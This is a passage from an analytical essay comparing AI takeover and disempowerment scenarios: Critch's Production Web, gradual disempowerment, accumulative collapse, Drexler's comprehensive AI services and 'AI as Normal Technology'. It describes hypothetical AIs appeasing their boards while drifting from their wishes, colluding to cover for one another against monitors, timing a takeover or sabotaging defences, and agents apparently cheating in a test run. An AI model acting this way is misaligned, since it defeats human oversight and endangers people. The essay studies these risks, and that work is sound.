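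Christiano wrote in the same comments that failure "should happen soon after it becomes possible", and that there were easier ways to fail than losing a war against a united humanity. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the attack comes about two years after the first date on which a takeover attempt would probably succeed. In Christiano's Part II the gap may be only weeks, because many separate systems are responding to a crisis that none of them controls. People would then have very little time to act between becoming vulnerable and finding out, so nearly all the useful work would have to come earlier, while the AI systems were still behaving well.

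## The Production Web and gradual disempowerment: loss of control without a rebellion

Christiano expected even the slow decline in his story to end with machines taking power by force. In Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), people lose control of the economy and eventually die out, and in the main versions no AI system rebels. Companies automate one job after another to keep up with their competitors, until they no longer need people and people can't shut them down. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument about the economy, culture and the state together in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Critics of both works have asked why anyone with a loyal AI adviser would let this happen.

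### A walk to a restaurant

Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, wrote the story to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, a social process that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group follows whoever is in front, and the people in front may change several times.

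Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who helped with the concept, said that roles explain the outcome of such a process better than particular agents do. To understand a market, for example, it may help more to know whether it has monopolies and unions than what one company plans to do.

Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete. Similarly, it may be easier to persuade a whole group of friends to eat elsewhere than to keep one of them away from a restaurant. A robust process probably has something that keeps it going in the same direction. In his story this is competition, which eliminates companies that produce too slowly. Such processes can also be useful, and Critch would like companies to compete to supply regulation of AI because that might protect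 society in the same self-sustaining way.

### How the companies stop needing people

In version 1a of the Production Web, technology companies sell software that studies a business and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also manage their staff directly and settle disputes. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives.

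The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest and start trading with one another. They supply materials, land, buildings and power, and a new kind of manufacturer uses robots to turn these into almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.

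Each company now behaves roughly as if its goal were to produce as much as possible. Its real objectives are hidden in the parameters of software that developers trained to run a business well. Goods are cheap and plentiful. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records that would have shown them what was going on.

People eventually become certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to live and machines don't, gradually run out.

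Critch then retells the story with different agents taking different steps.

| Version | What gets automated first | How governments lose track |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management, then engineering | The companies stop using banks, which leaves no records to audit |
| 1b | Engineering, then management | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management, then engineering | Banks automate and companies file reports, but countries relax their rules to attract business |
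| 1d | Deal-making, then almost everything within about a year | The changes look beneficial, and governments respond too slowly |

People do most to protect themselves in version 1c. Governments demand regular reports on how the companies spend their money and how this will benefit society. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries have to loosen their own rules or become unimportant. Some citizens ask for a shutdown and a return to human-run production. Officials find no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so the shutdown never happens and the story ends the same way as the earlier versions.

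These retellings explain the concept well, but they are weak evidence that the outcome is robust, because Critch wrote all of them and kept the ending fixed. He changes who does each job but keeps competition equally strong. He doesn't try a version in which, for example, the largest economies agree on common rules, which is the sort of change he thinks would help.

### A faster economy and an accidental war

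Version 1d starts with a company called CoinMart, which wants people to use its new digital currency and releases free software that can negotiate deals in it. Developers use the software to create decentralized autonomous organisations (DAOs), businesses that run on code. By day 60 there are dozens. By day 90 many can predict how human institutions will behave, and some soon run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies to push them into deals. By day 150 DAOs do business with almost every major company.

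One DAO builds free houses, eventually 100,000 a day, and gives some homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't call for regulation. At the start of the second year, another DAO gets every nuclear power to give up its nuclear weapons, partly by sending lethal drones to pressure some of the leaders. The public celebrates. Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory builds five more a day until its materials run out. With unlimited materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

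Version 1d is an exception among Critch's versions because of the drones. Organisations run by AI threaten heads of state with death and take away some of governments' most powerful weapons. This is hard to see as anything but defection, and it places the attempt early in the second year. Hardly anyone recognises it as an attack because the result is nuclear disarmament, which people had wanted for decades.

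Critch also describes a "flash war" in which no AI seeks or gains an advantage. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers act on what the systems report. In both versions, a system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. More reliable detection would make this less likely, but the countries would still rely on threats of annihilation. The point of no return comes when the retaliation begins.

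### What it means to be unable to stop them

Versions 1a to 1c have no attempt date. The recognition date is when people become certain about the companies' objectives. By then they are already "unable to stop them from operating", so the point of no return comes earlier. In 1c, a shutdown is still possible when citizens first ask for one, but it would take a civil war, and at some later date even a war would fail. The time of that first request is a point of no return in Kokotajlo's looser sense, since people could still change course but won't.

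First feasible success is harder to find, because it depends on what is stopping people from closing the facilities. Critch calls the facilities "well-defended", which suggests that something would fight back if people tried. If so, there was a first date on which it would have won. That date would be a decisive moment without an attempt, much like the one Agent-5 passes in *AI 2027*.

People might also be unable to stop the companies because they depend on them. As an invented example, suppose automated companies grow all of a country's food, the country has three months' supply in storage, and people would need 18 months to rebuild their own farms. The software would obey an order to shut down, but the order would cause a famine, even with no AI in a position to defect. Dependence alone wouldn't make this a point of no return, because obedient software could keep growing food for 18 months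 while people rebuilt the farms. People would be trapped only if the companies wouldn't cooperate with a slow handover, or if a country that attempted one would lose out to its rivals.

Board members in the story worry that they can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". They have little evidence to go on, because both would look much the same as long as the companies still need people's goodwill. The courts don't help either. Under the consumer welfare standard used in antitrust policy, they consider whether a company's conduct harms consumers, and these consumers are getting better goods at lower prices. A board could learn more by asking its company to do something expensive, such as closing a profitable factory or paying out most of its wealth. If the company found reasons to delay, that would warn the directors, possibly while they could still act.

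### Would companies with loyal AI do this?

Christiano questioned the story in the comments on Critch's post. He thought it described AI that was misaligned in the ordinary way and put the blame on competition. His argument has four steps:

1. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would automate just as fully as any other, join the same network of trade, and produce just as efficiently.
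2. Competition therefore rewards companies for producing a lot, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds.
3. A faithful AI would use the proceeds as the shareholders wished, and shareholders want to stay alive.
4. If the shareholders end up with nothing, the AI was not faithful to them.

The second step could fail if looking after people were so expensive that companies doing it went out of business. Christiano thought the cost would be tiny. He estimated that if investors on average reinvested 99% of their income and one investor reinvested only 95%, that investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is smaller, about a third.

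On the third step, he asked what a loyal automated chief executive would do as the disaster approached. It could explain the situation to its board, since the outcome would also be terrible for the company. If food and oxygen were running short, it could work as hard to secure them for its shareholders as it did to find electricity for its factories.

Carl Shulman similarly argued that if governments' AI advisers were loyal enough not to lie blatantly, leaders would hear about the danger and could force everyone to slow down. A handful of governments have most of the world's power, and they regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than human extinction. Shulman thought most of the risk would be removed if each AI were reasonably well aligned to its own user, though great powers might still knowingly take enormous risks.

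Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small faults add up. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that a million of them are all right is practically zero. In his version, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without them. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the directors tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes one harder to reach.

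Christiano considered this AI a central example of misalignment. It keeps the board happy from day to day while moving further and further from what the board wants, and in the end it doesn't give the shareholders' property back. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how difficult the meetings were. If a small team could check the AI in a couple of days, it would start out only slightly misaligned, and better rules might restore the checks. If checking took a large part of the effort of training it, Christiano's description would fit better.

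Critch also expected the parts of each society that care only about production to cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves do, because simple goals are easier to agree on. Christiano asked for an example and pointed out that an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese rivals would lose to one that charged for them. In the weakest part of his reply, Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. Companies loyal to their shareholders could make the same deal, so it gives companies that care only about production no advantage.

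The two agreed that alignment and cooperation both matter, but still disagreed about which needed more researchers. Critch put at least a 10% chance on rival cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity dies out. He gave no more than about 3% to a single system taking over the world.

They would also expect different evidence. If Christiano is right, the companies' AI would resist or deceive shareholders who demanded their money back, so a determined shareholder could expose the problem. If Critch is right, people would lose control by knowingly granting a series of permissions, and an investigator could find each one in board minutes.

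### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Culture depends on people too, since beliefs that kill their followers or make them unproductive tend to disappear. Coauthor David Duvenaud argues that democracy spread largely because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and richer economies. If AI can do the work and the fighting more cheaply, governments lose that reason to treat their citizens well.

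Workers could lose bargaining power over their government without any change to the constitution or their right to vote. Suppose taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's revenue and taxes on AI companies supply 5%. A general strike would threaten most of the budget, so ministers have to listen to workers. Now suppose the shares are 5% and 80%. Workers could still strike, but they would threaten little of the budget, and ministers would be very careful not to upset the AI companies.

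*Position*, a version of the paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, explains why people may not be able to use one institution to protect another, for instance by voting for laws that preserve jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use some of their economic power to influence policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers and gain more economic power. Decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement eventually lose their positions to others who don't. People might therefore see what is happening and still be unable to coordinate against it.

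In this account, no AI has to want power or deceive anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. In the path it models, AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. Much of the remedy comes late and consists of making sure people's needs are met. Meeting those needs might keep everyone alive, but it wouldn't give people back any influence over the institutions they depend on.

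Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the decline separately in each area:

- In the economy, they would track people's share of income, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision.
- In culture, they would look at how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are.
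- In the state, they would follow the complexity of legislation (as a sign of whether people can still understand it), the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and whether democratic processes still affect what governments do.

Most of these indicators measure how much people rely on AI, not how much control they have lost. A company whose owners have delegated every decision to a loyal AI would get the same score as one whose owners can no longer change anything. The last indicator comes closer to capturing loss of control because it tracks whether outcomes still change when people want them to. It is also the hardest to measure, especially if AI has helped shape what people want.

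### A decline that ends in collapse

Gradual disempowerment could happen while people still have electricity and well-stocked shops. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive takeover with an accumulative path, which is also slow but ends in collapse.

In the decisive case, one superintelligence reaches into every part of society, and nothing checks its power as it grows. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage particular parts of society, and damage to one part makes the others more fragile. Society may partly recover between shocks, but each new one is harder to absorb than the last.

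Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

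The cyberattack was fatal because society had already lost the ability to recover. The same attack on a healthier society might have caused a terrible month. The attack therefore isn't quite the point of no return. It also isn't a decisive moment in the sense of first feasible success, because no AI system ends up in power. The ability to recover is also lost early in Christiano's correlated automation failure, but here the AI systems don't have to seek influence. As in his story, that ability could return for a while if governments repaired their power grids or people regained some trust in the news.

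One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread. But most societies recovered from it, so it is little evidence that a collapse would be permanent, which is the part of the hypothesis that most needs support.

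She thinks decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole financial system. These bodies would need to know which thresholds are critical, a question she leaves to other research.

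### Would people with loyal advisers notice?

The 2025 essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the theory need either misaligned AI or a small group of people gaining most of the power. Wages may disappear, but the income will then go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50%. AI may produce most culture, but people with money will still decide what to consume, and seeing others manipulated into misery by AI will put them off it.

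The essay's main challenge is that, if alignment works, the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies can have truthful superintelligent assistants, which will tell them that they are about to lose control. There are perhaps a few dozen of these leaders, few enough to make a deal, and they have every reason to want one. The author thinks extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than every human losing power despite successful alignment.

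The author also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking over a hundred times faster than a person, could work on alignment for years while society slowly declined. If they were fairly well aligned to begin with, they should be able to solve the rest of the problem. If they were sabotaging the work, the scenario would become one of power-seeking AI. And because the decline is gradual, people could study it as it happened and respond better than they can today.

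Kulveit replied that this picture overstates leaders' control over their institutions. A chief executive or prime minister often serves the institution as much as directs it, and an AI that works for the institution will do the same. If a president asked a government AI how to escape the trap, it might agree that the problem was serious but decline to help weaken the government, because that would be illegal. An AI loyal to the president personally might help, but this would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship, and citizens and officials would fight it.

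Kulveit also doubted that ownership would protect people. Property rights exist only while a state enforces them, so people who live on investments depend heavily on the state's continued goodwill. Money doesn't guarantee cultural influence either. Kulveit pointed out that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan affect what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer than they are.

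A separate discussion of the paper included a simple model of why good advice might not be enough. Two competing groups each have an AI. The first tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The second gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. The first group wins because its AI has one fewer restriction, and its human members are no longer in charge.

A critic answered that the second group's AI could seek power in the same way and let people decide later what to do with it. The AI would only have the added expense of keeping the people alive, and food currently costs about 1% of the world's output. The critic accepted that the second group would be worse off if alignment were still unsolved. In the critic's example, the group is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. It stops for a month to work on safety,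 which has a 50% chance of success. It stays ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance, so it wins with its AI under control one time in six. If alignment were already solved, it would not need to stop and would win half the time.

Much depends on whether safety precautions reduce a group's relative power once or continually. In an invented example, a group that gives up 10% of its relative power once still has 90% ten years later, while a group that loses 1% every month has about 55% left after five years and 30% after ten. The first group could remain a major power indefinitely, but the second would have to slow its rivals down or give up its precautions. The critic expected a one-time loss. Defenders of the paper expected the loss to continue, partly because checking whether a new system is safe keeps taking substantial resources even if the system is aligned.

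*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes the best case its author could for the other side. About twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them, and companies stop selling the ones that give unwelcome warnings. People who do hear the warnings treat them as political attacks. Countries can't agree to slow down, because one country's AI can verify another's only by inspecting its training data and code, and neither country trusts the other's AI enough to allow that. Anyone who wants to stay competitive ends up using AIs that divert over 99% of what they produce to their own purposes. The author found this scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

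This version answers the objection about advisers, but it assumes imperfect AI to do so. Together with the exchange between Critch and Christiano, it suggests that good alignment would probably protect at least some people but might not protect everyone else. If a few dozen leaders keep control because they listened to their advisers, most of humanity may still pass a point of no return, much as the public might in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

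### Kings, crowds and resistance

Kulveit compared the people nominally in charge of future institutions to the British monarch. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has very little say in how the government uses it. A reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, James II was deposed after trying again, and the French Revolution showed later monarchs what could happen if they refused to give way. On this view, the closest parallel would be AI systems taking some countries by force while others surrendered without a fight.

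The history also suggests that people might find out they had lost control only when they tried to use it. A king could believe in his powers until that point, and so could the general in Christiano's story, whose machines ignore his order.

Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out serious opposition, and expects trouble to start much earlier. People act on what they expect, as in a bank run, where customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Jedlička calls a sudden break in social life caused by people expecting superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives, a "social singularity". It might involve mass movements for and against the technology, or countries choosing very different rules.

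This criticism applies less to Critch than to Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, Jedlička's main targets. In version 1c of the Production Web, citizens organise and demand a shutdown, but too late, after the economy has come to depend on the companies. Opposition that began years earlier, out of fear of what was coming, would face much weaker companies. Jedlička doesn't claim it would succeed, and offers historical comparisons mainly as a guide to what might happen. But a society that fought over AI before the systems became powerful would at least find out whether it could still switch them off.

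## Comprehensive AI services and AI as normal technology: no AI in a position to win

In most of the scenarios so far, AI systems become strong enough to defeat people, or people come to depend on them too heavily to stop them. Two models of advanced AI avoid both outcomes. In Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), AI outperforms people at every task, but this ability is spread across many separate services, none of which could win a conflict. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) describes AI that spreads slowly through institutions, which keep control of it. Safety in both models still depends on people, who must build strong defences before anyone builds a dangerous agent in Drexler's, and must keep limiting what AI systems can do without permission in Narayanan and Kapoor's.

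### AI as a set of services

Drexler wrote his book-length study at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, partly in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom was mainly concerned with agents, meaning systems that pursue goals in the world, and with the possibility that one of them would improve itself until nothing else could match it. Drexler starts from how engineers actually develop AI. Better AI lets them automate more of the tasks that people do. These include the parts of AI research that people still do, so AI will gradually take over those too. AI then speeds up the development of better AI without any system having to rewrite itself.

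Eventually this process can supply a new service for almost any task, which is why Drexler calls the model comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Customers can also order agents, but these are one product among many and don't contain the system that developed them. For example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars can collect data from its whole fleet, train a better driving model centrally, and test it before sending it to the cars, so each car doesn't have to learn from its own trips.

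Translation shows how a very capable service might stay harmless. A superhuman translator would need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but its task ends once it has turned one piece of text into another. Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals would give an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this applies to goals with no limit in scope or time. Surviving longer or acquiring more resources would not help a system translate a sentence. He writes that the well-optimised parts of an AI development process would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Training a system harder on a limited task should even make it safer, because any effort it spends on other plans is wasted.

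The earlier rule for acting or waiting assumes that the AI would value a successful takeover. If training has produced a translator that cares only about the translation, as Drexler's does, it has no reason to attempt a takeover now or wait for a better chance. But one of Christiano's influence-seeking systems would also translate well, because good work would earn it more responsibility.

Drexler expects larger jobs to be broken down into limited ones. In his account of curing cancer, some systems would run experiments while others modelled cells or compared rival proposals, and doctors, patients and regulators would keep the decisions the law already gives them. Other researchers had worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments.

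The need for speed ends the board meetings in Critch's story, and Drexler accepts that it will push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategy, because an AI that could make excellent decisions could also offer a leader several excellent options. American nuclear strategy took decades to plan, yet it allows for a very fast response. A leader might still have little real control if the AI chooses which options to offer, so this argument depends on advisers that people can trust.

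### Why the AIs might not conspire

People would need other AIs to check a superintelligent adviser's work, and those AIs might cover for it, as the misaligned AIs do for one another in *AI 2027* and in Veld's scenario. Drexler argues that designers can make such collusion very difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and know that they are all in the same position. It is also easier if it can succeed despite a few defectors.

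Drexler would reverse these conditions:

- Many systems with different training and knowledge propose answers to each question.
- Other systems have the job of finding faults, and any one of them can expose a misleading answer.
- Every copy starts without any memory of earlier questions, so it can't build up a relationship with the others.
- Each system receives the information that its own task requires and little about the wider situation.

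Engineers have ordinary reasons to work this way, since competing proposals and independent critics tend to produce better answers.

As an invented example, suppose 30 critics review a deceptive plan and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. If their chances are independent, the plan gets past all of them only about 4% of the time. If the critics are copies of one model and always behave identically, it gets past them 90% of the time, no matter how many copies there are.

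Some theorists imagine superintelligences that infer from very little evidence that others like them exist, and then cooperate without communicating. Drexler answers that systems this clever would also infer that there are systems unlike them, including some whose job is to expose plots, and would conclude that a plot was too risky.

Drexler's argument covers systems that answer questions, not systems that already run factories or armies. It also assumes that engineers can control what information each system receives. Exposing a plot helps only if people can recognise a true accusation, which they can't in Christiano's story about the cameras. The critics in Drexler's proposal would have to make this possible, perhaps by pointing to flaws that people could verify for themselves.

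The copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* meet nearly all of Drexler's conditions for collusion. In the slowdown ending, they can no longer sustain their lies once OpenBrain isolates them, as he would expect.

### Defences that come first

Drexler reasons that if AI services can develop any kind of AI, they can also develop a superintelligent agent with open-ended goals. He thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it, but he claims that even an unaligned agent of this kind need not threaten a world that has prepared for it.

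Bostrom had described "superpowers", such as exceptional skill at hacking or strategy, that could let an AI take over. An AI has a superpower in his sense only if it is far better at something than the rest of civilisation combined. An agent could therefore have enormous abilities by today's standards but no superpowers, if the services around it were just as capable.

Before any such agent existed, Drexler would have AI systems compete in simulations, with some designing attacks and others designing defences. The simulations would favour the attackers' methods, while the defenders would have far greater resources. People would then deploy the successful defences, monitor what untrustworthy actors could physically do, and keep enough force available to stop them. An agent could still attempt a takeover in this world, but it would fail, so the scenario would have a date for the attempt but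 none for when a takeover first became feasible.

All of this depends on the defences coming first. Drexler writes that superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. If they only "readily could", people may be able to build the defences in time and still decide not to pay for them.

Suppose, to take invented dates, that adequate defences are ready in 2035. An agent that first appears in 2037 never gets a good chance to win, but one that appears in 2033 may be more capable than anything that could stop it, which would bring back Bostrom's decisive moment. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* can wait because its chances keep improving. The 2033 agent's chances would fall sharply in 2035, so it would probably act before then or try to stop people from finishing the defences.

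Defences that are ready in time must also stay under human control. The AI systems helping to design and run them would have more computing power and physical force than any outsider, so they would be in a position to win if they were misaligned and worked together. Drexler's case for prepared defences therefore relies on his case against collusion, which he makes only for systems that answer questions. He calls the plan an abstract sketch and leaves open how competing governments would agree to it.

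Drexler does expect general warnings, because small failures usually come before large ones. Small aircraft crashed before large ones, and low-power nuclear reactions came before nuclear explosions. Developers of advanced AI will have worked with many weaker versions and will know what sort of surprises to expect. This is reasonable for accidents, but an agent that was waiting for its chance would try to avoid small failures. Drexler also doesn't say how people could tell that agents were getting ahead of the defences, although his argument for safety depends on that comparison.

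### Would people build agents instead?

Agents might outcompete services, since customers may prefer one system that handles everything. Drexler replies that a coordinated set of services could look just as seamless to the customer, while giving developers separate parts they can test. This shows that services could match agents in quality, but is weaker evidence that they would be as cheap or as quick to build.

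Drexler himself describes an agent that some people would find very tempting. Its makers give it access to the internet and train it to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet that some share prices will fall, and crash a power grid to make sure they do. He considers such agents an especially difficult problem.

A collection of services might also turn into an agent without anyone intending it. An economy full of AI services would acquire resources, protect itself and improve its technology, much as a power-seeking AI would. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, a word for the way plants grow towards light, and argues that an economy, like an ecosystem, has no will. But he concedes that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that connected services could develop risky, agent-like behaviour. His argument answers the fear of a single scheming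 mind fairly well, but it is less effective against Critch's scenario, in which companies use up the world's farmland and oxygen without a common will.

Drexler shares a third worry, that people will build dangerous agents even if services are better. That possibility makes preparing the defences more urgent, and it means a few reckless developers could undo the safety everyone else had gained by using limited services.

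### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's study came out. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but it turned out that a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023, Drexler thought his model still fitted reality quite well, because companies were adapting general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions. He also conceded that general agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them despite their limited value. He found it far from reassuring that language models could readily play the part of a hostile AI, but he expected the main threat to come from people who were reckless, malicious or hungry for power.

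Kokotajlo drew a different lesson in an online debate that year. He argued that AI could have developed in the modular way Drexler described, but that a few large companies had each built one large model instead. The copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and much the same values, with no rival factions among them. He thought that if they ever plotted a takeover, they would act much more like one agent than like an economy of separate services.

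His opponent replied that GPT-4 was still a limited service with no long-term plans, that different instructions could give copies different values, and that nobody had yet seen large groups of copies coordinate. Both could be right, because the same model might behave like a service in ordinary use, while its copies would cooperate closely if training ever gave them a dangerous goal. For Drexler's argument, it matters whether different jobs and extra training make copies different enough to expose one another.

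The AI products of 2026 don't settle this. In May, Google reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't reported checking whether the agents had copied existing code. They still thought the project added to the evidence that teams of agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help.

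Google organised its team of agents much as Drexler would recommend. The task had a definite end, the agents had specialised roles, and software restarted any that got stuck. After the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, Google added measures against cheating, including an agent to detect it. But if the detector and the workers were copies of the same model, they might have the same faults, as Kokotajlo would expect.

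Personal agents, which companies began to sell widely in 2026, fit Drexler's model less well. Booking a flight is a limited task, but an agent has far more scope than a translator if it remembers past conversations, can use its owner's email and bank card, and sometimes acts on its own initiative. Companies were selling something like Drexler's services, but built on general models more like the ones Kokotajlo described.

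### Slow adoption and limited power

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, are more concerned with what happens to AI after it is built than with how engineers build it. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes what they see as the median outcome. They expect AI to transform society about as much as electricity or the internet did, while people and organisations stay in charge and spend more of their working time controlling AI.

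*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from a new capability to its effects into four stages. Developers have to achieve the capability and then turn it into a useful product. Users then have to learn how to work with it, and organisations and laws have to change. Any stage can take a long time. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them, and this changed only when ChatGPT began to select them automatically. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

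An AI system would gain power through the same slow process. However capable it is in the laboratory, it can't run an electricity grid until a utility connects it, regulators approve it and human operators hand over control. Many institutions make such decisions separately, and they can stop or reverse them. This model has no decisive moment because the main limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by becoming more intelligent. If it refused an order, the people who gave the order could still enforce it.

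The AI might try to persuade people to remove those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They don't treat human ability as fixed, since people also improve with better tools, including AI. If they are right about persuasion, an AI would find it harder to gain power that way. But in *AI 2027*, officials follow Agent-5's advice because they believe it serves their interests, so Agent-5, which is far better at politics than any person, doesn't have to persuade them to act against those interests.

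In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI would spread slowly. AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it, without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of control is possible, doesn't look particularly hard, and requires no scientific breakthrough. Their argument for control is largely separate from their argument about slow adoption.

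Slow adoption gives people little protection against attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can use a new AI capability without waiting for an organisation to change. The same would be true of an AI that hacked into a utility or stole computing power. Adoption also faces fewer barriers inside an AI company, where most of the early events of *AI 2027* take place and each new model goes straight to work on AI research.

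Kapoor and Narayanan propose to meet these dangers with resilience, which means spreading defences throughout society so that no single failure is disastrous. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They return to the choice in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Governments have had some success in limiting nuclear weapons because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the core methods for building AI are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rival countries can match the leading systems within months. They are more open to mild measures such as testing models before release, because tests could give defenders time to prepare.

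If resilience works, it delays the point of no return, because people can still recover from attacks they failed to prevent. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Their model, like Drexler's, depends on defences that people may not build.

### What would count against the normal view

Narayanan and Kapoor write that a technical breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, and that a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to it. They predict that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. AI's fast progress in 2026 therefore doesn't refute their prediction by itself.

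*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include people who wrote *AI 2027*, gives a clearer test. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They doubt this will happen, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from real-world use, which would limit the pace of progress.

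A model that mastered unfamiliar jobs as quickly as a top professional, straight out of the laboratory, would be strong early evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Hospitals, armies and ministries handing critical decisions to new models within months of their release would also be hard to explain on that view. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if developers build it. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

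"AI as Normal Technology" also covers only a limited period. It doesn't claim that progress will stop at the level it describes, and it says that what comes next is unknown, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. Its framework is compatible with a slow route to strong AGI, which might be able to win a conflict with people. The paper places no decisive moment in the period it considers possible to plan for usefully, but it doesn't rule one out later.

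### Common ground with the authors of *AI 2027*

The joint article grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who attended, wrote the first draft. By November Kapoor and colleagues had settled on eleven points of agreement, though serious differences still underlay several of them.

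| Subject | What both sides accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It behaves like a normal technology | How soon that period will end |
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
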